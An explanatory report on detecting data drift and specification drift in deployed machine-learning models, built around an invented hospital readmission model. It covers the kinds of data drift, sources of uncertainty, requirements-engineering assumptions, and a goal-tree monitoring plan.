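# Data drift and specification drift in deployed machine-learning models: how to detect them and trace them to the system's goal

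## What can change after a model is deployed

A deployed machine-learning model can stop serving its purpose because of data drift or specification drift. Data drift occurs when the people or events the model makes predictions about, or the way they turn out, no longer resemble those in the data used to build it. Specification drift occurs when the organisation comes to need a different prediction but the model's stated task stays the same. The model may still perform that task very well.

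The Stanford course notes *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022) open with a typical case. A company hired consultants to build a model that would predict how much of each grocery item it needed the following week. After six months of work, the company deployed the model (put it into live use, or "production") and was very happy with the results. A year later, the company's numbers were down, and the model was consistently overestimating demand for some items. The story comes second-hand from an unnamed executive, so it proves little by itself. But Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) also hold that checks before release are not enough to keep such a system reliable, in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources.

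They also distinguish the model, which is a function learned from data, from the system that makes it useful. The system consists of the data sources, the servers, the application that receives the predictions, and the people who act on them.

### A hospital example

This example uses an invented hospital group that discharges 10,000 patients a month. Without intervention, 12% of them (1,200 people) would be readmitted within 30 days. On the day of discharge, a model uses each patient's record to estimate their chance of readmission. The software flags the 1,000 patients at highest risk, of whom 360 (36%) would be readmitted without intervention. Nurses telephone all 1,000, and the calls prevent 20% of those 360 readmissions, or 72 a month. The other 288 are still readmitted, as are 840 patients who weren't flagged, so the monthly total is 1,128 instead of 1,200.

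The system goal is the real-world effect that the group wants from the whole system, including the nurses. Here, it is fewer avoidable readmissions. The model can't prevent readmissions by itself. Many conditions must hold for an accurate prediction to lead to a patient staying well at home, and a goal tree is a diagram of those conditions. An indicator is a quantity that staff measure in production to check one of the conditions, and an alert is the message sent when an indicator crosses its threshold.

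Engineers fitted the model to training data, the records of past patients. Each record has a label, the known answer that the model learns to predict. The label is 1 if the patient came back within 30 days and 0 if not. In production, engineers do not know a patient's label until the 30 days are up, a wait called the label delay.

### Three kinds of data drift

Write X for what the record holds at discharge and Y for the label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of record and outcome turns up, and it splits into two factors:

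P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is how common each kind of patient is. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is how likely a patient with a given record is to return, which is what the model tries to estimate. The joint distribution P(X,Y) can also be factored as P(Y) P(X|Y), as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains. Here P(Y) is the overall rate of return, and P(X|Y) is how common each kind of patient is among those who return and among those who don't. Data drift is any change in P(X,Y) over time. Staff look for it by comparing current production data with reference data, often the training data or data from an earlier month.

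The kinds of drift are easier to tell apart in a numerical example where the record shows only whether the patient is over 80. A fifth of patients are over 80, and 20% of them return, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall return rate is therefore 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%, as expected.

**Input drift** is a change in P(X). For example, the group takes over a hospital in a retirement town, and the share of patients over 80 rises from 20% to 30%. If each age group still returns at its old rate, P(Y|X) has not changed, and statisticians call this covariate shift. The overall return rate still rises, to 13%, because more patients are over 80. The model's estimate for any one patient is as good as before, but if the training data included few over-80s, its estimates for them were always unreliable and now affect more patients. The nurses can still make only 1,000 calls, while the number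 of likely returns has risen to 1,300.

**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a strike shuts the outpatient clinics for a month, patients of every kind come back more often, and the overall rate of return rises from 12% to 18%. A third of the returning patients are still over 80, and the mix of patients who stay home hasn't changed either. Over-80s now return at about 29% and the others at about 15%, so the model underestimates the risk for both groups. The odds of return have risen by the same factor, about 1.6, in each group, so multiplying every patient's predicted odds by that factor would correct the predictions.

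**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X). For example, after a new heart-failure clinic opens, the return rate for patients with heart failure falls from 25% to 15%, although their records look the same as they did last year. The model still ranks them near the top of the list, so nurses call them ahead of patients who need the calls more. The nurses' calls have a similar effect, lowering the return rate among flagged patients from 36% to 28.8%. If a team retrained the model on those outcomes without accounting for the calls, it would underestimate how likely these patients are to return without a call.

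These categories overlap. In the strike, P(Y|X) changed as well, so by the strict definition label shift is usually concept drift too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* avoids the overlap by reserving "concept shift" for cases in which P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) both change. Label shift can also be hard to distinguish from input drift in practice. During the strike, before any labels have come in, the only visible sign is that the share of over-80s has risen from 20% to 20.9%. A small input drift would look identical, but staff should expect a return rate of 12.1% if the cause is input drift and 18% if it is label shift. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone can never determine which it is.

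The names for these changes vary between fields. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that researchers who study data streams often use "concept drift" for any kind of change. It uses the terms of Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012), who proposed "dataset shift" as the general term and reserved "concept shift" for a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

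Drift also varies in its timing. Sudden change happens all at once, as when the strike closes the clinics on a Monday. Gradual change builds up over months or years, as when a town's population ages. Recurring change returns periodically, as chest infections do every winter.

Any of these changes can be harmless. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitoring, draws on practitioners' reports that many shifts are harmless and that some failures occur without a detectable shift. A harmful shift is a change in the data that raises the model's error above a tolerance stated beforehand.

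### Broken data and changed software

The data a model receives can change even when the patients have not. For example, a ward's new scales might report pounds instead of kilograms, so a 70-kilogram patient enters the model as 154. Or an update to the admissions form might drop the field for earlier hospital stays, and the software fills the gap with zeros, so every patient appears to be new to the hospital. Leest and colleagues call this unnatural drift, as opposed to natural drift, which comes from changes in the outside world. Unnatural drift has to be fixed by repairing the data feed, because retraining the model on the faulty numbers would build the fault into it.

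A statistical comparison cannot identify why the data changed. Leest and colleagues give the example of a shop's model that predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users drop, which triggers an alert. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer can wait. A competitor's sale may have drawn the young customers away, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the format of the logs without telling anyone.

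The model or the software around it can also change, even when the data doesn't. For example, an engineer might restart a server and it loads last year's version of the model. Or a new release of the nurses' application might sort the 1,000 names alphabetically instead of by risk, so that on busy days the nurses don't reach the names after S. Naveed and colleagues list five layers where such faults can start: data preparation, the model's predictions, the planning and use of tools (in AI agents only), the servers, and the application where people use the output. A fault in one layer can show up in another. Ordinary software monitoring may miss it because the system keeps running and returning valid-looking answers.

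### When the task goes out of date

The changes described so far do not alter the model's task. The specification is the stated task: what the model predicts, how staff assign the labels, which measure they use to judge the model, and where they may use it. In the hospital's specification, the model predicts a return within 30 days. The label is 1 for any unplanned return that keeps the patient overnight, whether as a full admission or under observation. The measure is the share of the 1,000 flagged patients who would return, and the model is for adults on general wards.

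Wording a label takes more care than it may seem. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Its 30-day readmission measure counts unplanned readmissions to certain kinds of hospital (CMS, 2017). It excludes planned readmissions and any unplanned readmission that follows a planned one within the 30 days.

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish what designers want (the ideal specification), what they write down for the machine (the design specification), and what the machine then does (the revealed specification). The design specification is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Of the three, it is closest to the hospital's specification, though it covers only the objective that the model learns from.

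A specification fault is a mismatch between the specification and the system goal, whether it was present at deployment or arose later. Rudner and Toner describe an Amazon tool that rated job applicants after training on the CVs of people the company had hired before. The tool used similarity to past hires as a proxy for merit, and it marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool. This fault was present from the start, and so is one in the hospital's system. The hospital's goal concerns avoidable readmissions, but its label counts all readmissions, so the model may fill the list with patients who would be readmitted even if someone phoned them.

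Specification drift is a specification fault that arises after release, because the goal, the rules or the setting changed and the specification did not. For example, in July 2026 CMS decided to add patients on private Medicare plans to the measures in its readmissions programme, shorten the assessment period from three years to two, and introduce a new measure for sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS finalizes 2.3% hospital pay bump, mandatory joint replacement model*. A hospital that had built a model to match the old measures would have to check whether it fits the new ones.

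The term "specification drift" has no settled meaning, and other sources use it differently from this report. The blog post *Specification Drift and SLUMP* (2026) applies it to coding agents, AI programs that write software, when they work over long sessions and build something subtly different from the request. The post draws on *When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026), which describes the problem as faithfulness loss under emergent specification, or SLUMP. This means that the finished code is less faithful to the design when the agent learns the design bit by bit. The researchers gave two coding agents the design of a published method, either all at once or spread over about 60 requests. With the whole design up front, the final code scored higher for faithfulness on 16 of 20 papers with one agent and on 14 of 20 with the other. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed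 AI Agents* (2026) reports drift after a move to new development software, when three of six specified personas were missing and three unspecified ones had taken their place. In all these cases the specification is right and the system departs from it, which is the reverse of the hospital's problem.

When software engineers worry about a stale specification, as participants did in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), they mean a document that nobody updates as the code changes. The hospital's specification has instead fallen behind a goal, which is closer to "criteria drift." *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) takes that term from Shankar and colleagues, who use it to describe how people's standards change as they look at a model's output.

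Other authors would not need a separate term for specification drift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in loan policy as a common example of concept shift. A changed label definition could be classified the same way, since P(Y|X) generally changes when staff change the rule for assigning Y. But knowing that P(Y|X) has changed is not enough to decide what to do next.

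A better test is to check whether the labels staff gave last year's patients are still right for the goal. If they are, the data drifted, and if not, the specification did. The heart-failure clinic is a clear case of data drift, since the hospital would still count last year's returning patients as readmissions today. Training on newer data labeled the same way will correct the model after data drift, but not after specification drift, because the new labels would also be wrong for the goal.

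The test covers only labels, where specification drift can be confused with concept drift. Other parts of a specification can become outdated while every label stays correct. For example, if the group lost half its nurses and could make only 500 calls, a measure based on the top 1,000 would no longer be appropriate.

### The observation-stay case

Suppose the hospital group now stops counting a night under observation as a readmission. Observation is a billing status under which the hospital charges for the stay as outpatient care, as the Los Angeles Times' *Medicare Advantage Rule Limits Reversal of Approved Hospital Stays* explains. The care may be no different. Observation patients are often on ordinary wards, and *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* calls their stays indistinguishable from inpatient ones.

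Suppose that one return in six is an observation stay, both among flagged patients and among everyone else. Leaving aside any effect of the nurses' calls, the readmission rate falls from 12% to 10% on the day of the change, and the share of flagged patients who would be counted as readmitted falls from 36% to 30%. Patients are no better or worse off, but the drop could look like label shift on a chart.

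The result of the test depends on why the group made this change. The finance office might have wanted to match Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which fines hospitals for high readmission rates and counts a return only if the hospital bills both stays as inpatient care. If the goal is still to spare people another night in hospital, last year's labels remain correct and the specification has not drifted. Instead, the data is broken because the outcome column is missing a sixth of the returns it should contain, and restoring them would fix it.

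Medicare data suggest that the measured fall in readmissions depends heavily on which stays are counted. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* examined 8,944,295 hospitalisations from the years around the programme's introduction. The readmission rate appeared to fall by 1.48 percentage points, but by only 0.66 when the researchers counted observation stays both as first stays and as returns. However, *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* cites researchers who found the growth in observation stays too small to account for the fall, and adds that most work on the question is observational and cannot firmly establish causes.

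The invented group has a different reason. Its doctors now regard a night of observation as good care because it catches trouble early and often prevents a longer admission. The goal no longer includes preventing such nights, but last year's labels and the model's specification still count each one as a failure. The labels are now wrong, and the specification has drifted. Of the 360 flagged patients who would return, 60 would come back for the observation that the doctors want them to have, while the nurses try to persuade them not to.

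The old records are still worth keeping if they show which returns were observation stays. Staff can rewrite the rule, relabel last year's patients and retrain the model without waiting for new patients. In *Hospital Performance Under Alternative Readmission Measures Incorporating Observation Stays*, Sabbatini, Parrish and colleagues did the relabelling step with real data by computing three versions of the 30-day readmission measure, with and without observation stays, for Medicare patients from a single year, 2017.

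## Why a model's uncertainty cannot be removed

Relabelling would bring the hospital's model back in line with the doctors' goal, but the model would still make mistakes, and nobody could predict which patients it would get wrong. Some of this uncertainty comes from chance and some from the limits of testing. The rest arises because the hospital might later use the model differently or want something different from it. More data, a better model and monitoring can each reduce part of the uncertainty, but even together they can't remove all of it.

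### Chance in the outcome

Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 36 of them will return. A model that predicts no returns is wrong about 36 patients, and one that predicts all 100 will return is wrong about 64. A model that predicts a return for a random share q of the patients has an expected error rate of 0.64q + 0.36(1 − q), which is lowest when q is zero. Any model that makes yes-or-no predictions from these records therefore has an expected error rate of at least 36%.

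A model that gives each of these patients a 36% chance of returning can be exactly right about the group, and the hospital ranks patients by such probabilities. But the nurses still don't know which patients will return, which is one reason 640 of their 1,000 monthly calls go to people who would have stayed at home anyway.

More records of the same kind would only make the 36% figure more precise, and a better model couldn't lower it using the same fields. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, points out that a new field can help. Suppose the hospital starts recording whether patients live alone. Half of the 100 do, and 56% of them return, compared with 16% of the others. The model can now predict a return for those who live alone and no return for the rest. It is wrong for 44% of the first group and 16% of the second, so the minimum error falls from 36% to 30%. It can't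 reach zero, because some causes of readmission, such as a fall in the second week at home, haven't happened yet when the model makes its prediction.

Monitoring can show whether patients like these still return at 36%. It can't show which of them will.

### Finite evidence

Errors above this minimum depend on the model and on how much data engineers had. The white paper *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) divides the error on new data into irreducible error, bias and variance. Bias arises when a model is too simple for the pattern. For example, a model that adds up points for each diagnosis will miss the added danger of two diagnoses that are far more dangerous together than apart. Variance arises when a model fits chance patterns in its training sample, so that training on another year's patients would have given different estimates.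 More training data reduces variance. A more complex model reduces bias but increases variance, so engineers have to balance the two.

Test data are limited too. Suppose engineers test the model on records from before the nurses' calls began and find that 360 of the 1,000 patients it flags returned. Because of sampling error, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 33% to 39%.

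Rare failures need far more cases. Suppose doctors check the model's scores for one dangerous error, rating a patient with advanced heart failure among the safest tenth, and find no such error in n patients. Let p be the true rate of these errors, and assume that every patient carries the same independent risk. The chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, since at any higher rate a clean run would be even less likely:

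(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the doctors therefore need about 30,000 patients without an error, which is three months of discharges. One error among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

The rule assumes that conditions don't change. If the group takes over the hospital in the retirement town, 30,000 clean cases from before the takeover are weaker evidence about its current patients. The bound also applies only to the overall mix of patients. If 300 of the 30,000 came from the kidney ward, the bound for that ward is 3/300, or 1%. Monitoring lowers the bound each month if doctors keep checking the scores and conditions stay the same, but the bound never reaches zero.

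### Models that test equally well

Two models can get the same test score but behave differently once conditions change. In the hospital's records, patients with many earlier stays might also tend to take many medicines. One model might use the number of earlier stays and another the number of medicines, and both might score equally well on old records. If an update to the admissions form drops the field for earlier stays, only the first model fails.

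In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data, which is test data from the same source as the training data. Underspecification can occur even when the prediction task suits the goal, so it is not a specification fault, despite its name.

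The paper's simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 a day with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 a day with a D of 2 days. But at the peak, about 30% of the population would be infected in the first case and less than 5% in the second. In the paper's simulation, models that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

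Researchers trained the same neural network many times, changing only small details such as the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting values. They confirmed that all the versions scored about equally on ordinary test data, then ran stress tests on data that differed in ways that matter in practice. Fifty versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A version's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the altered ones.

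The medical results were more mixed. Ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease differed from one another more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. This gap was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), although only 287 images came from that camera type. For a model of skin conditions, chance could explain most of the extra variation between skin types, and the researchers described those results as exploratory.

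The case most like the hospital's was a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its 15 versions scored within about two points of one another. D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests to examine how far the predictions depended on the timing and number of lab tests, which reflect ward routines as well as patients' health, and again reported underspecification.

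More records from the same source do little to separate models that fit those records about equally well. Data from different conditions or outside knowledge can separate them. Epidemiologists, for example, use studies of patients to estimate how long people stay infectious. Without such checks, staff may not learn how their model behaves under new conditions until conditions have changed.

### Use outside the intended conditions

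The hospital's model is for adults on general wards. If a manager starts using it on maternity patients, the old test results don't show how accurate it is for them.

Automated-driving engineers call the permitted operating conditions the operational design domain. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, work out these conditions for a car that parks itself. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and trace the events that could lead to it. They then list the conditions that affect each event, such as fog, poor light or a wet road, and set a measurable range for each. They refine the ranges using simulated drives, in which the car may fail even when every condition is within its range.

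Hospital staff can remove much of this uncertainty by setting the software to refuse patients outside the model's limits. Monitoring works well for limits that staff have written down, such as a minimum age. For limits that nobody thought of, staff can use novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, but it won't catch everything. They can also collect data on maternity patients and retest the model, but this extends the limits only as far as the new data reach.

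Time also limits how certain a model can be. Kläs gives the example of a model that recognises the German traffic signs of 2016. The following year, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs. Because test data always come from the past, he concludes that concept drift is unavoidable in the long term in any sufficiently complex setting that doesn't depend on stable physical laws alone.

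### Doubt about the specification

Nothing in the hospital's records could have revealed beforehand that the doctors would change their minds about observation stays. *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues, reports on a 2023 seminar about software that adjusts itself while running. It lists new customer needs, new regulations and new market rules among the reasons a system's goals may change.

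They also distinguish parametric uncertainty, about the value of a known quantity, from structural uncertainty, which arises when people can't model the situation accurately. Research on self-adjusting software has mostly dealt with the parametric kind. Uncertainty about whether the hospital's calls prevent 20% or 15% of readmissions is parametric. If the calls also prompt some patients to come back sooner, and nobody has accounted for that, the uncertainty is structural.

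Adding more records labelled under the old rule or using a larger model can't correct a wrong specification. Monitoring can show signs that the specification doesn't match the goal, but people have to decide what the goal is.

### Two ways to classify uncertainty

Kläs uses a classification of uncertainty into three nested layers, which he and a colleague, Vollmer, proposed in the same year. Model fit, at the core, is the uncertainty that remains when a model receives good data in its intended setting. Data quality adds the uncertainty from poor inputs, such as a blurred image or a patient's guessed weight. Scope compliance adds the uncertainty from using the model outside its intended setting. Model fit calls for ordinary testing, data quality for measurement of input quality, and scope compliance for checks on the limits of use.

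Data quality can be hard to account for within the model. Knowing that an image has low resolution doesn't help a model name the object in it, so training tends to discard that information, even though it is useful for judging how much to trust the answer. Kläs mentions building a separate model for the uncertainty as one solution.

Uncertainty from chance and limited evidence falls under model fit, and uncertainty about the maternity patients falls under scope compliance. Underspecification starts in model fit, but its effects may appear only outside the tested setting. The scheme does not cover a wrong specification, because all three layers concern error measured against the stated label.

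A more common division is between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is an introduction to this distinction. On the usual view, more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Model fit contains both, since the 36% minimum error is aleatoric and variance is epistemic. The distinction helps a team decide whether to pay for more data.

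The example of patients who live alone shows why the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is disputed. With one extra question on a form, the hospital could avoid some of the supposedly irreducible error. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) cites researchers who would replace the two categories with a spectrum. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites work that questions whether the two can be cleanly separated in models with a high capacity to fit data.

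The most thorough criticism is *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024), which calls existing discussions incoherent because researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. In one popular method, engineers take several versions of a model, calculate the uncertainty of their averaged prediction, and subtract the average uncertainty of the individual versions. They treat the remainder, which reflects disagreement between the versions, as epistemic uncertainty. But with limited data, it is only an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and it can be highly inaccurate. For example, five versions of the hospital's model might all have learned, before the heart-failure clinic opened, that heart-failure patients have a 25% risk. The true rate is now 15%, but the calculation gives zero epistemic uncertainty because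 the versions agree.

Bickford Smith and colleagues would start instead from the decision a person has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. They define uncertainty as the loss that person should expect, given their beliefs, from the best available choice. For the patients with a 36% risk, if a wrong yes-or-no answer has a loss of 1, the best choice is "no" and the expected loss is 0.36. If the loss is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, the best choice is to state 36%, and the expected loss is 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.23. The reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount by which more data should lower the expected loss. This measure still depends on beliefs that may be false, so the researchers keep it separate from accuracy against real outcomes.

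### The two-worlds argument

Even unlimited data would leave some uncertainty if it contained only inputs and predictions. Suppose the hospital group could be in one of two worlds. In World A, the heart-failure clinic never opened, and 25% of heart-failure patients return. In World B, it opened this month, and 15% return. The patients discharged this month are the same in both worlds, so P(X) is identical and only P(Y|X) differs.

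The group runs the same model in both worlds. The model's predictions depend only on the records, so the same mix of records produces the same mix of predictions, including a 25% risk for heart-failure patients.

The records, the predictions, the training data and the model's internal workings all have the same distribution in World A and World B. The output of any monitoring method that uses only these inputs therefore has the same distribution in both worlds too, however many records it uses. If the method raises an alert 90% of the time in World B, it also raises one 90% of the time in World A, where nothing has changed. If it estimates the return rate for heart-failure patients, that estimate must be wrong by at least 5 percentage points in one of the worlds.

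The argument fails if an assumption rules out one of the worlds. Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same, so World B can't occur. Engineers can then reweight the model's past errors to match the new mix of patients, if the old data included enough patients of each kind. Under label shift, P(X|Y) stays the same, so a change in the overall return rate must also change the mix of records, as long as returning patients' records differ from other patients'. Engineers can also assume a limit on the change. For example, if no group's return rate can move by more than 2 points, the model's estimate for heart-failure patients can be at most 2 points further off than before.

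Every method for estimating accuracy without labels needs an assumption of this sort, and no one can confirm it from the inputs and predictions. Evidence for it has to come from another source, such as a manager who knows whether a clinic has opened.

Staff could also usually tell the two worlds apart by following 200 heart-failure patients for 30 days. Leaving aside the nurses' calls, they should expect about 50 returns in World A and 30 in World B.

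But even complete outcomes can't show whether the specification is right. Two hospital groups could have identical records, predictions and labels, and both count observation stays as readmissions, while doctors in one group regard a night under observation as a failure and doctors in the other regard it as good care. The specification then fits only the first group's goal. Because the groups' data are identical, no analysis of the data could reveal this difference, so someone has to ask the doctors.

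### Larger models and constant retraining

Larger models can be more accurate and still have these problems. D'Amour and colleagues also tested Big Transfer, a scaled-up image classifier, which averaged 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. But its 30 versions still differed much more under stress than on ordinary photographs. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.8 points on pixelated images and 1.9 on images with altered contrast, compared with about 0.1 on ordinary ones.

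Both models are old, so these figures don't show how much today's systems vary. But the limits from chance and from the two-worlds argument don't depend on a model's size. A larger model would work from the same discharge records, 36% of the patients with identical records would still return, and the model's inputs would still be the same in World A and World B.

Kläs lists retraining on recent outcomes as one response to concept drift. It helps, but it always comes late because of the label delay. Suppose the group retrains its model every month on the latest 12 months of patients with known outcomes. Six months after the heart-failure clinic opens, only five of those 12 months come from after the opening, because the sixth month's outcomes aren't complete. The average return rate for heart-failure patients in the training data is then 20.8%, still well above the true 15%. With a shorter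 training period, the model would catch up sooner, but it would have fewer patients to learn from and so more variance.

Retraining also makes some earlier test evidence obsolete. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one particular trained model, not to the method that produced it. If the hospital replaced its model every month, doctors could check at most 10,000 patients for each version. Even if they found no dangerous errors, they could not show that a version's rate of such errors was below about 3 in 10,000.

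Ishikawa and Matsuno (2018), in *Continuous Argument Engineering*, accept that uncertainty is intrinsic to systems built with machine learning. They point out that nobody can deduce how such a system will behave on untested inputs, and that its requirements and surroundings are uncertain too. This complicates a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They propose that developers keep analysing and updating the argument. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also warn that a fixed safety argument can quickly become obsolete. Their method recalculates confidence in the parking system while the car is running, using current measurements of conditions such as light and fog.

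## Writing down what must hold for the goal to be met

To keep a safety argument up to date, staff need to know which measurements matter. The hospital group can identify them before release by starting from its goal and listing everything that must be true for the calls to keep patients at home. Staff then choose an indicator for each item, so that someone notices if it stops being true.

Starting early, before the nurses begin calling, also lets staff count how many of the highest-risk patients return without a call. This figure is hard to get later because nobody can directly observe how many of the patients who were called would have returned otherwise.

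### The assumptions between a model and its goal

The reasoning comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). Jackson explains in *The meaning of requirements* (1997) that a requirement is a condition on the world outside the machine. A specification is more limited, giving programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about that world.

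A machine can therefore meet its specification while the requirement fails. To show that the requirement will be met, engineers also need assumptions about how the world behaves:

S, K ⊢ R

S is the specification, K is the assumptions about the world, and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from S and K. In their course slides *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

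In the hospital, R is the system goal, fewer avoidable readmissions. S might be that the software lists the 1,000 patients with the highest scores on the day they go home. This S covers only what the machine does, so it is narrower than the hospital's full specification. K must then include the facts that nurses call the people on the list, that many of those people would otherwise return, and that a call can prevent their return. If the nurses never open the list, the software still meets S, but no patient benefits.

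A learned model complicates the division between S and K. An engineer can prove from the sorting code that the highest scores come first, but not that 36% of the patients at the top would return, because that also depends on the patients. Part of the 36% claim therefore belongs in K, as an assumption that new patients resemble the old ones, even though the claim sounds like a description of the model. Data drift can make that assumption false without any change to the software.

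K also has to include the assumption that the labels count the returns doctors want to prevent. Specification drift makes that one false.

If the logic is sound and the goal is still not met, something in S or K must be false, so the list of assumptions is also a list of things to monitor. Staff can't tell from the formula whether the list is complete, so they need to keep measuring the goal as well.

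### The goal tree

Measuring only the goal would reveal problems too slowly. The calls should lower the monthly total by 72 readmissions, but chance alone gives that total a standard deviation of about 30. If the calls lost half their effect, the 36 extra readmissions in a month could easily be mistaken for chance variation. The total would also rise if the group took in older patients, even if the calls were still just as effective.

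A goal tree splits the goal into parts that staff can check separately. For the hospital, the top of the tree is a multiplication:

readmissions avoided = patients called × share who would return × share of those prevented

= 1,000 × 0.36 × 0.20 = 72 a month

Requirements engineers extend such a tree downwards by asking how each condition comes about. For the last factor, suppose that nurses get through to 80% of the patients they call, and that a conversation prevents 25% of the returns among those patients. Together these give the 20%. The tree then looks like this:

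- The calls avoid enough readmissions (72 a month)
  - Nurses call the flagged patients (1,000)
    - Discharge records reach the software the same day
    - Enough nurses are on duty
  - Enough of those patients would return without a call (36%)
    - The records are complete and correct
    - Patients with similar records return about as often as before
    - The labels count the returns that doctors want to prevent
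    - The patients are adults from general wards
  - The calls prevent enough of those returns (20%)
    - Nurses speak to the patients (80%)
    - The conversation helps (25%), which requires that patients can get the appointments nurses recommend

The tree can show the effect of a change that no statistical test on the records would detect. After the doctors changed their minds about observation stays, only 30% of flagged patients had a return worth preventing. If the calls prevent a fifth of each kind of return, they now avoid 60 unwanted readmissions instead of 72.

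### Setting the thresholds

Suppose the group decides that the calls are worth their cost if they prevent at least 60 readmissions a month. If only one factor falls, it can drop to 60/72, or 83%, of its expected value before the calls miss that target. Depending on which factor falls, the minimum is 833 calls, a 30% share of patients who would return, or a 16.7% share of readmissions prevented.

Those thresholds are too loose if the factors can fall together. With all three at 83%, the calls would avoid only 42 readmissions, and no indicator would have crossed its threshold. To guarantee 60 when all three fall by the same proportion, each must stay above 94%, the cube root of 60/72. The thresholds are then about 940 calls, 34% and 19%.

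Staff can count calls exactly, but the other two factors are harder to observe. After the calls, 28.8% of flagged patients return, but staff can't tell from that rate alone how many readmissions the calls prevented. If 36% would have returned without a call and the calls prevented a fifth of those returns, or 72 readmissions, the rate is 28.8%. The rate is also 28.8% if 32% would have returned and the calls prevented a tenth of those returns, or only 32 readmissions. To tell these cases apart, staff need a comparison group of similar patients who don't get a call.

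The share of patients the nurses reach is much easier to track. If a conversation still prevents 25% of returns among the patients they reach, nurses must speak to at least 75% of the patients to keep the total share of returns prevented at about 19%. Staff can check every week whether the nurses meet that threshold.

### The written monitoring plan

The plan turns the tree into a table. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example.

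| What must hold | Indicator | Alert when | How often | Owner | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses call the flagged patients | Patients called in the past month | Below 940 | Weekly | Nurse manager | Bring in cover and call the highest risks first |
| Enough of them would return | Return rate of flagged patients after the calls | Outside 26–32% | Monthly, after the 30-day wait | Data scientist | Compare predictions with outcomes on each ward |
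| The calls prevent returns | Return rates with and without a call in a randomised trial | No clear difference | Yearly | Chief nurse | Redesign the calls |
| Records are complete | Share of records showing no earlier stay | 5 points above last year's share | Daily | Data engineer | Repair the feed; nurses choose patients by hand meanwhile |
| Labels match the goal | Labels a doctor would change among 50 recent returns | More than 3 | Quarterly | Medical director | Rewrite the rule, relabel and retrain |
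| Patients are within the model's limits | Children or maternity patients on the list | Any | Daily | Data engineer | Remove them and find out how they got there |
| Nurses reach patients | Share of called patients a nurse speaks to | Below 75% | Weekly | Nurse manager | Add evening calls and correct phone numbers |
| Patients can get follow-up care | Wait for an outpatient appointment | Over 7 days | Weekly | Clinic manager | Reserve places for flagged patients |

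How often to check a condition depends on how quickly it can fail and how soon staff can find out. A broken data feed affects more than 300 patients a day, so a monthly check would catch it far too late. Checking return rates daily would help little, because the labels arrive after a delay.

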